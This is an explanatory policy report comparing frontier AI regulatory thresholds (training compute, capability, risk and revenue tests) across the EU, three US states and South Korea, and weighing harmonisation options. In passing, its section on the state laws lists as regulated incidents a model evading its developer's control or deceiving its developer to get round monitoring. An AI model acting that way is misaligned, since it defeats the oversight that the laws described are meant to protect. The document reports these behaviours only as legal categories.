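# Harmonised or jurisdiction-specific thresholds for frontier AI regulation

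## What is a frontier AI threshold, and what does it mean to harmonise one?

"Frontier AI" is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single one of these models can write software, answer scientific questions and plan tasks. A handful of jurisdictions (countries, blocs such as the EU, or states such as California with their own laws) now have laws specifically for these models. Lawmakers fear that criminals or terrorists could use one to attack infrastructure or develop a biological weapon, and some also fear that developers could lose control of one. Each law identifies the models it covers with a threshold, which is a point on a stated measure above which the rule starts to apply to a model or its developer. Governments have chosen different thresholds, and some have chosen none, which raises the question of whether one international threshold would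 work better than separate ones for each jurisdiction.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, gives as a main reason for having a threshold the need to identify the models that could do the most harm while leaving small companies, academics and individual researchers alone. If a law instead put the same duties on every AI model, a university group that trained a small translation model would owe the regulator the same safety tests and incident reports as a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model, and the regulator would have to read them all. On this view, a threshold is a first filter, and what the developer of a model above it has to do depends on closer scrutiny.

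### Four kinds of threshold

A compute threshold is based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take roughly a thousand of these chips running at full rated speed for a year, and more in practice because real training runs fall short of that speed. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, which is much of the appeal of this kind of threshold.

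A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. Most of the detailed examples come from companies' own safety policies. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk if, among other things, it can automate an attack from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. Finding out whether a model can do this requires testing it, not just a calculation. EU law mixes compute and capability. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), one legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes for models above 10^25 FLOP, though a developer may contest the presumption.

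A risk threshold states how much harm, and how likely, is too much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, take an example from aviation, where US rules say that a failure which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI the calculation has more steps. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one kind of cyberattack as

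E = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm per success. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. Expected harm is $100 million. A new model comes out, attempts rise to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, and expected harm becomes $225 million. A risk threshold of $100 million in added harm would catch this model, which adds $125 million. Anterola and colleagues also multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model. If restricting it to vetted customers halves the exposure, the added harm is $62.5 million and the same model falls below the threshold, although its training compute has not changed at all.

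A risk threshold combines a severity with a likelihood, but the laws of California and New York put a number only on severity. Anterola and colleagues report that both laws define catastrophic risk by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage.

The remaining kind of threshold is a developer-size condition, which is based on the company rather than the model. California's frontier law, SB 53, applies some of its duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. The law also has a compute threshold, so it doesn't cover a high-revenue company whose models all fall below that threshold.

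### Thresholds that trigger duties and thresholds that forbid

Under most existing laws, a developer that crosses a threshold may continue but takes on duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model or reporting accidents. A threshold can also be a limit that nobody may cross.

Whether a lower threshold is stricter depends on what happens when a developer crosses it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with two thresholds. Training below 10^22 FLOP is unrestricted, training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval and monitoring, and training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards the most advanced AI as an extinction risk. The EU starts to presume systemic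 risk at 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which the draft treaty bans training. By their estimate, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A company that trained a similar model today would face no such presumption in the EU but would break the law under the draft treaty.

A conditional limit falls between a duty and a ban, and lets a developer proceed once it has adequate safeguards. Koessler and colleagues see capability thresholds as limits of this kind, and regard compute as too crude a proxy for risk to decide whether a dangerous activity may go ahead. They also note that regulators in other industries often combine several thresholds. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. For risks in between, many industries use a framework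 that requires an operator to keep reducing the risk until further steps would cost grossly more than they are worth.

### What governments can harmonise

*Policy Harmonization* (Majone, 2014) defines harmonisation as making the rules or policies of different jurisdictions "identical or at least more similar". It reports the legal scholar David Leebron's classification, in which governments can harmonise specific rules, broader policy objectives, general principles (such as "the polluter pays"), or institutions and procedures. A frontier threshold is a specific rule with four parts: the measure, the number, the way of measuring, and the duty it triggers. Governments can agree on any of these without agreeing on the others.

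Disagreement about the measure is the hardest to spot, because both sides may use the same words. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for cyber risk, but OpenAI's refers to what the model can do and Google DeepMind's to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. If one government copied OpenAI's policy into law and another copied Google DeepMind's, both would have a cyber threshold, but there would be no direct way to tell which was stricter.

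The number in a threshold gets the most attention, and the EU's and California's differ by a factor of ten, but the duty it triggers matters as much. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required developers above its compute threshold mainly to notify the government and to share test results and security measures. The EU also requires developers above its own threshold to assess and reduce the risks.

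There is no standard method for counting training compute, as both Heim and Koessler and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* observe. The main dispute is over what to include. Pre-training is the long initial run on a large, general body of data; fine-tuning and similar steps then adapt or improve the result. The EU counts all of it, plus the compute used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argued in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of the pre-training compute, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. They also argued that other companies often fine-tune the same model many times, so regulators would have to keep re-measuring it. Their argument from size has probably weakened since. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that improvements in capability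 increasingly come from work done after the initial training.

Two countries can adopt the same compute threshold and still regulate different models. For example, countries A and B might both set theirs at 10^26 FLOP, but A counts only pre-training compute, while B counts all compute. If a developer "distilled" a model by training it on a larger model's outputs, B's count includes the compute used to train the larger model. B also exempts developers with revenue below $500 million.

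| Model | Developer | Covered in A? | Covered in B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training, 2 × 10^25 afterwards | Large company | No | Yes, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Distilled with 10^25 FLOP from a model that took 2 × 10^26 | Large company | No | Yes |
| 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP of pre-training | Start-up with $50 million in revenue | Yes | No |

The two countries classify every model in the table differently, and neither is consistently stricter. Two California bills differ in similar ways. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, and set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuned versions of covered models, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the cost condition. Its text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, counts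 compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. The first model in the table would be a frontier model under SB 53 but would probably have fallen outside SB 1047.

Anterola and colleagues, who write more about companies than countries, build this lesson into their definition. They define harmonisation as a common minimum and a shared measurement procedure, with each company free to set itself a stricter threshold.

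### The arrangements on offer

Full uniformity and full national freedom are the two ends of a range.

| Arrangement | May a country be stricter? | May it be laxer? | What a developer active in two countries must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| National thresholds | Yes | Yes | Both countries' rules |
| Uniform threshold | No | No | One threshold |
| Common floor | Yes | No | The floor, plus any stricter national rule |
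| Mutual recognition | Yes, for its own developers | Yes, for its own developers | The home country's rules |
| Tiers that differ by country | As the agreement allows | As the agreement allows | The tier that applies in each country |

National thresholds could converge over time. Majone distinguishes harmonisation that governments arrange in advance from harmonisation that emerges as they compete, watch one another and copy what works. A uniform threshold resembles what EU lawyers call total harmonisation, in which the common rule replaces national measures on the same problem.

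Mutual recognition became well known through the EU Court of Justice's 1979 *Cassis de Dijon* judgment. Under that principle, member states treat each other's rules as essentially equivalent to their own, so a business that is lawful in one state can operate in all. Majone thinks the high hopes for it were largely disappointed because politicians and officials still preferred central rules. For AI, *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls for national laws that differ in content but let a developer reuse its compliance work in other countries. Accreditation bodies already have international agreements to recognise each other's certifications, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether their national body has signed one. But a shared certificate helps only if the countries accept the same test.

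Tiers let an agreement require more of some countries than of others. For example, it might require full testing where companies train frontier models and only reporting elsewhere. An agreement, with or without tiers, can also offer reluctant countries transfers, meaning money, technology or access in return for accepting a rule. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would make access to the newest AI chips conditional on taking part in a frontier regulation scheme. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure as inducements, backed by sanctions.

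### What "better" could mean

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the arguments for and against international coordination and makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues note that companies often deploy a model far from where they built it, so the harm may occur in another country. Without strong coordination, they say, countries will find it harder to deal with harm that crosses borders, firms that relocate to avoid strict rules (regulatory arbitrage), governments that lack the capacity to regulate, and incompatible standards that split markets or make safety measures less effective. The drawbacks they list are a loss of national sovereignty, fewer regulatory experiments, long negotiations between countries with different priorities, and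 less room to adapt rules to local culture, economy and institutions. They leave open where coordination is necessary and what form it should take.

These gains and losses depend on the arrangement. Mutual recognition would spare developers duplicate work and let national experiments continue, but it would not stop a firm from moving to the laxest participating country, and might well encourage it. A uniform threshold removes that incentive among participating countries, provided they also impose the same duty and measure the threshold the same way, but it reduces their sovereignty and their room to experiment.

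Whether an arrangement performs better therefore depends on the criterion, and there are at least six. One is how much it reduces catastrophic risk, and another is how much compliance costs. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on cooperation between government AI safety institutes, argues that aligned standards let companies spend on safety what they would otherwise spend on reconciling conflicting requirements. Divergence also burdens small firms more, because most cannot afford to build different systems for different jurisdictions as large firms can.

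Fit with national preferences usually favours jurisdiction-specific thresholds, because a harmonised policy is what Majone calls "a sort of average" and may suit some of the people under it only roughly. Willingness to join matters because a strict threshold that three countries accept may protect less than a milder one that includes every country with a frontier developer. A common threshold does not solve the problem of enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the existing compute rules it examines rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

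The last yardstick is ease of correction. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that any legal threshold must be able to change as the technology does. Heim and Koessler note that more efficient training methods are a reason to lower a compute threshold over time, while evidence that the covered models are fairly harmless is a reason to raise it. Two governments could therefore update the same threshold in good faith and end up with different ones. Updating is difficult even within one jurisdiction. According to another California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed the Attorney General's power to adjust SB 53's definitions by regulation while the bill was going through the legislature. A number written into a treaty would be harder still to change, unless the parties had agreed on a quicker procedure beforehand.

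## Which thresholds apply where, and how far do they differ?

At least five jurisdictions have laws that identify frontier models by their training compute: the EU, South Korea, and the US states of California, New York and Illinois. At the end of 2026, the laws of the EU, South Korea and California are in force, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, while the other four use 10^26.

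| Jurisdiction | Measure and number | Developer-size condition | Main duties above the threshold | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | High-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP | None | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, ensure cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |
| California | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | All developers: basic transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | 1 January 2026 |
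| New York | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | As in New York. Large developers also need a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 FLOP, alongside criteria that the minister publishes | None in the compute test | Risk management and user protection over the system's whole life, reports to the ministry | 22 January 2026 |

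### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest model duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version of 27 July 2026, a model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which benchmarks and other technical tools can establish, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

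The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets the capability test, but it does not presume that a model below that number is harmless. If a company found a much more efficient training method and matched the best models on the market with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, no presumption would apply, but the model would still meet the capability test and the Commission could designate it. The criteria for designation, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and compute or a substitute for it, such as the cost of training or the energy used.

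The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises whenever a better model comes out, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were developing at the time. A model just above the threshold in 2026 may be well behind the frontier. Its developer would then have a better argument for contesting the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities than the developer of a similar model had in 2024.

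Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The Commission can do this by delegated act, without a new law. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus amended other parts of the AI Act but not Article 51.

The EU also has a lower tier, which covers all general-purpose models. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as one criterion for such a model, along with the ability to generate language, images or video and to do a wide range of tasks competently. A model below 10^23 FLOP can still qualify if it shows "significant generality", which the guidelines don't define. *EU AI Act* summarises the duties of developers in this tier as technical documentation, information for companies that build on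 the model, compliance with copyright rules and a published summary of the training content. Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP have these duties as well as the systemic-risk duties in the table.

Article 51 sets no condition on the developer's size, so the same presumption applies to a start-up and to Google. The article has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*.

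### California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model in almost the same words, as a model with broad training data and general output, adaptable to many tasks, whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The definitions appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the Californian law, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315.

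Each law also defines two levels of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a small laboratory controlled by a large company is a large frontier developer. Money raised from investors is not revenue, so an independent start-up that has raised billions stays below the threshold if it sold little in the previous year.

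Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report gives a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. This information mostly describes the product rather than assessing its safety. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents and must not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

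A large developer has many more duties. It must publish a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. It must also send state officials regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months. A developer might use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and a law that applied only to released models would not cover that period.

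The framework must cover the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities potentially catastrophic. California therefore uses a compute threshold to decide which companies must write a framework, but lets each company set the capability thresholds in it. Suppose company A commits to adding safeguards once its model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and company B only once its model can help an expert. Both could comply with SB 53 while treating the same model differently. If company A then broke its commitment, California could penalise it, even though company B had never made the same commitment.

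"Catastrophic risk" has a fairly narrow meaning in these laws. The deaths, injuries or damage must arise from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. "Critical safety incident" is narrow too. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft of weights that hurt nobody would probably not need to be reported under this definition. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

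The laws differ mostly in procedure. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. In all three, an imminent danger of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours. New York and Illinois also require large developers to pay a share of the cost of administering the law and to file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, which they must renew every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, while New York's Act has no section on this.

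Illinois has gone furthest on outside checks. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor examines compliance with the law and the company's internal controls, so a company that carefully followed a weak framework could get a good audit.

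The main penalty provisions apply only to large developers. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Illinois's engrossed bill has the same amounts as New York's law. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.03% of that revenue. A small frontier developer that never published its transparency report would break the law in all three states but would not face these penalties.

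New York's rules were originally further from California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the original Act identified large developers by compute rather than revenue, and allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The 2026 amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the penalties to a tenth of those amounts, but kept New York's shorter reporting deadline. New York made these changes without any agreement with California.

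Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois Act on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the audits following a year later. The safety framework requirement also starts in 2028. The sections on basic transparency reports and incident reports have no later date, which suggests they apply from the start of 2027.

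Nothing requires the three states to keep their thresholds the same. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions. It must align them with any federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow, and prefer definitions that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. Officials in New York and Illinois will make their own recommendations in reports due from January 2028 and January 2029 respectively. California could therefore raise its threshold to 10^27 before New York's first report.

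### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, took effect with its enforcement decree on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act requires safety measures for advanced systems, and the decree sets the compute threshold. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the Ministry of Science and ICT treats a system with at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute as "high-performance AI". The operator may then have to maintain a risk management plan and user protection measures throughout the system's life and report on them to the ministry. The ministry took the American figure of 10^26 into account when it chose the number, so South Korea also copied a threshold rather than negotiating one.

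It is less clear whether reaching 10^26 is enough by itself. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* describes the draft decree as covering systems that reached 10^26 *and* met criteria published by the minister, who would consider the state of the technology and the degree of risk. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the draft notices under the decree as covering systems above 10^26 *or* those otherwise designated as frontier or high-risk. If both conditions are required, the minister's criteria can only exclude models above 10^26, but if either is enough, the minister can add models below it, as the Commission can in the EU.

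According to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the Korean law has three tracks. One covers high-performance AI. The other two are transparency duties, which apply to generative AI among other systems, and governance duties for "high-impact" systems in sensitive fields such as healthcare. Neither of these two depends on training compute, so a model trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP can still be subject to Korean rules because of what it produces or where a company uses it.

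The EU and South Korea both have compute thresholds for frontier models, and the EU's is lower. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* is therefore misleading about these models when it contrasts Korea's technical thresholds with the EU's focus on applications. Its report that only a very limited set of models would meet the Korean threshold is more reliable. Korea's fines are also small. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* puts the maximum at 30 million won, or about $21,000, roughly a fiftieth of California's maximum for one violation.

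### Countries without a statutory threshold

The United States has no federal counterpart to the state laws. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (1 September 2026) noted that Congress had not yet enacted a comprehensive AI framework, although all three state laws let a developer meet some duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard if one is adopted. The federal government's 2026 measures, an executive order in June and a White House accord with AI companies in September, are voluntary.

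The UK and Japan have no statutory threshold for frontier models either. An opinion article claims that a framework from China's standards committee TC260 contains a compute number, but this is unconfirmed, so it is not a safe basis for counting China among the countries with a compute threshold.

A developer whose own country has no threshold may still have to meet another jurisdiction's. New York's Act, for example, covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in the state. It would apply to a British company that released a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations to customers in New York, even though no British law sets a threshold.

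### Three models under five laws

Suppose three companies each release a model in all five jurisdictions. Each company's revenue is the same this year as last year, and none of them contests the EU's presumption. The table shows which duties apply once the New York and Illinois laws are in effect.

| Jurisdiction | 3 × 10^26 FLOP, revenue $10 billion | 5 × 10^25 FLOP, revenue $300 million | 2 × 10^26 FLOP, open-weight, revenue $300 million |
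|---|---|---|---|
| EU | All systemic-risk duties | All systemic-risk duties | All systemic-risk duties |
| California | Safety framework, full transparency report, incident reports within 15 days | None | Basic transparency report, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York | As in California, but 72 hours for incidents, plus a disclosure statement | None | Basic transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours |
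| Illinois | Disclosure statement, transparency report and incident reports; from 2028 also a safety framework and audit | None | Basic transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours |
| South Korea | Safety duties, subject to the minister's criteria | None from the compute test | Safety duties, subject to the minister's criteria |

The company with $10 billion in revenue is above every threshold. It could probably write one safety framework for all three states, because the required topics are nearly identical, and reuse much of the underlying work in the EU and South Korea. It would make sense to report incidents within the 72-hour deadline everywhere, which would also satisfy California's 15-day rule, though the company would still have to file separately with each state.

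The duties on the developer of the 5 × 10^25 model depend almost entirely on where each jurisdiction sets its compute threshold. In the EU, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, and low revenue doesn't exempt it. It has no duties under the three American state frontier laws because the model is below 10^26, and that would be true even if the company had revenue of $30 billion. The model also doesn't meet South Korea's compute test.

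The open-weight model's developer counts as a frontier developer in all three states but does not meet the size condition for a large one, so it does not need a safety framework, summaries of risk assessments or an audit. It still has to publish a basic transparency report, because releasing the weights makes the model available for use, modification or copying, which the laws define as deployment. In the EU, the developer has the full systemic-risk duties. EU law exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

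Incident reporting is also weaker for an open-weight model than it appears in the table. The duty to report begins when the developer discovers an incident or learns of facts that point to one. If someone downloads the weights and uses them for a cyberattack from their own computers, the developer may never find out. One type of incident, unauthorised access to the weights, hardly applies when anyone may download them.

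If this company's revenue grew from $300 million to $600 million, it would become a large developer in all three states the following calendar year, even if its model did not change. In Illinois, the audit duty would begin 90 days after it became a large developer or in January 2028, whichever was later. Nothing would change in the EU or under South Korea's compute test.

SB 53 regulates small developers lightly, but its findings state that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, may in future develop models that pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed.

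### How many models lie above each number

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. That count is hard to compare with the Commission's "handful of companies" from December 2024, since one company can train several models. But a fixed threshold is likely to cover more models every year as computing power becomes cheaper and more companies can afford large amounts of it.

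Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast with 90% confidence that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. The wide ranges show how uncertain these forecasts are. At both the lower and upper ends of the ranges, a little under half of the models above the EU's 10^25 threshold would also exceed 10^26. The rest, like the 5 × 10^25 model, would have systemic-risk duties in the EU but no duties under the American compute thresholds.

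The same forecast suggests that the number of models covered grows because the threshold is fixed. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast was that it would capture only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The EU's capability test also moves with the frontier, but its compute presumption uses a fixed threshold.

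### Differences of number and differences of duty

The difference in compute thresholds affects only models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26, the 5 × 10^25 model would lose its presumption of systemic risk, and the five jurisdictions would agree about it unless it met the capability test or the Commission designated it. Nothing would change for the $300 million company with the open-weight model. The EU would still require a full set of evaluations and risk-reduction measures, while the American states would require little more than a product label.

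Suppose instead that the three states lowered their threshold to 10^25 and changed nothing else. The developer of the 5 × 10^25 model would have to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but would face no penalty under the main provisions for failing to do so. The EU would still require it to evaluate the model and reduce its risks, so the obligations would differ widely even though the thresholds matched.

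The three American state laws already use the same thresholds, but lawyers disagree about how much that achieves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and considers them a de facto national standard, while Skadden describes the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine is more persuasive about which models and developers the laws cover, since the compute threshold, the revenue test and the definition of catastrophic risk are the same. Skadden's description fits the duties better, because the states differ on deadlines, filings and the Illinois audit. Those differences fall mainly on large developers and are much smaller than the differences between any of the states and the EU. A company with $10 billion in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would gain nothing from a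 common compute threshold, because its model already exceeds all the existing ones.

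## Which kind of threshold can countries share: compute, capability or risk?

A shared threshold only works if regulators applying it to the same model reach the same verdict. It should also pick out the dangerous models. Regulators would agree most often about compute, but compute is only loosely related to danger. A risk threshold measures danger directly, as expected harm, but two regulators could easily get very different estimates. Capability falls in between. Countries can share a capability threshold if they also share the test, including details such as how many attempts the model gets.

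### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter mainly on practical grounds. A developer can work it out from the model's size and the amount of training data, and a cloud company can check the figure against its own records without seeing how the model works. Compute is also hard to game, because cutting it to stay below a threshold generally produces a weaker model. Scores on a benchmark (a standard test) are easier to game, since a developer may be able to make the model do badly on that test alone. Because training costs rise with compute, a compute threshold also keeps small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in rented chips and a run of 10^26 about $70 million, assuming a fairly low rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

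More training compute lowers a model's prediction error fairly predictably, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Lower error usually brings more capability, and more capability usually brings more risk, though risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Each of these relationships is loose, so compute predicts risk less reliably than it predicts error or capability. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute thresholds mostly to trigger duties that impose little burden or that a regulator can later lift, such as notification and testing, and let the test results determine whether further duties apply.

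Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published shortly after the veto of California's SB 1047 in 2024, adds that testing capabilities directly would still require a filter to decide which models to test. The number of users is a poor substitute for compute because nobody knows it until after release.

The EU comes close to this two-step design. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy" and give exceptions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the compute criterion for a general-purpose model but does not count as one. A developer whose model reaches the systemic-risk threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, according to the European Commission's *General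 FAQ*. If the Commission accepts the argument, the systemic-risk duties end. California's definition has no such step. A company that used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a mediocre model could therefore escape the EU's systemic-risk duties but still be subject to California's, even if both jurisdictions counted its compute the same way.

### Counting compute

Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method matters little, because the compute of leading training runs has grown about fourfold a year. A rough calculation partly supports them. Suppose models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and one regulator's counts are 20% higher than another's. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the two would disagree on 8% of these models. If one regulator's counts were double the other's, they would disagree on 30%. The larger figure has become more relevant as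 developers do more work after pre-training.

Compute is harder to count when one company modifies another's model. Under the EU guidelines, the second company becomes the "provider" of a new model, with its own legal duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm summary, explains that this test does not apply to the original developer, whose later fine-tuning always remains part of the same model. California's law instead adds the compute from later training to that of the original run. A modified model can therefore cross the EU threshold but not California's, or the reverse.

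| Derived model | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Company B adds 10^25 FLOP to an open-weight model that took 1.5 × 10^26 | B has no provider duties, since it added only 7% | Above the threshold, at 1.6 × 10^26 in total |
| Company B adds 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to a model that took 3 × 10^25 | B has systemic-risk duties, since it added 50% | Below the threshold, at 4.5 × 10^25 in total |
| A developer spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP on training a small model and 5 × 10^24 on generating its training data with a larger one | The law presumes systemic risk, at 1.1 × 10^25 in total | Below the threshold on either count |

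In the first case, B could argue in California that it did not train a frontier model, since someone else did 94% of the training. The law's wording doesn't clearly settle this. In the second case, B takes on every systemic-risk duty in the EU, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The third case is a form of distillation. New York's original law explicitly covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision, according to Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

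The one-third test can also treat two companies differently within one jurisdiction when they make the same change to the same model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if a company does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, and the model has systemic risk, the company must compare its modification with a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In the first case in the table, B's modification is well below the threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the original's compute. If B could not estimate the original's compute, the same modification would make it a provider.

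Companies could also modify a model one after another. If four companies each added 30% of the original compute, the final model would have taken 2.2 times the original compute, but none of them would have passed the one-third threshold.

Heim and Koessler propose counting only pre-training compute, which would remove most of these disputes. But this ignores work done on the model after pre-training, which, on estimates they cite, can improve it as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They suggest setting the threshold lower as a safety margin, perhaps by a factor of ten.

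### What compute misses

Better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute every year. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, a rate Anthropic's safety policy uses as an illustration, then after three years 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a model that would have taken 27 times as much, or 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, at the start. A model just under the EU's threshold could then match one that would have been well above California's three years earlier.

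The result depends heavily on the rate, which is uncertain. Heim and Koessler found only a few studies of it and no agreement on how to measure it.

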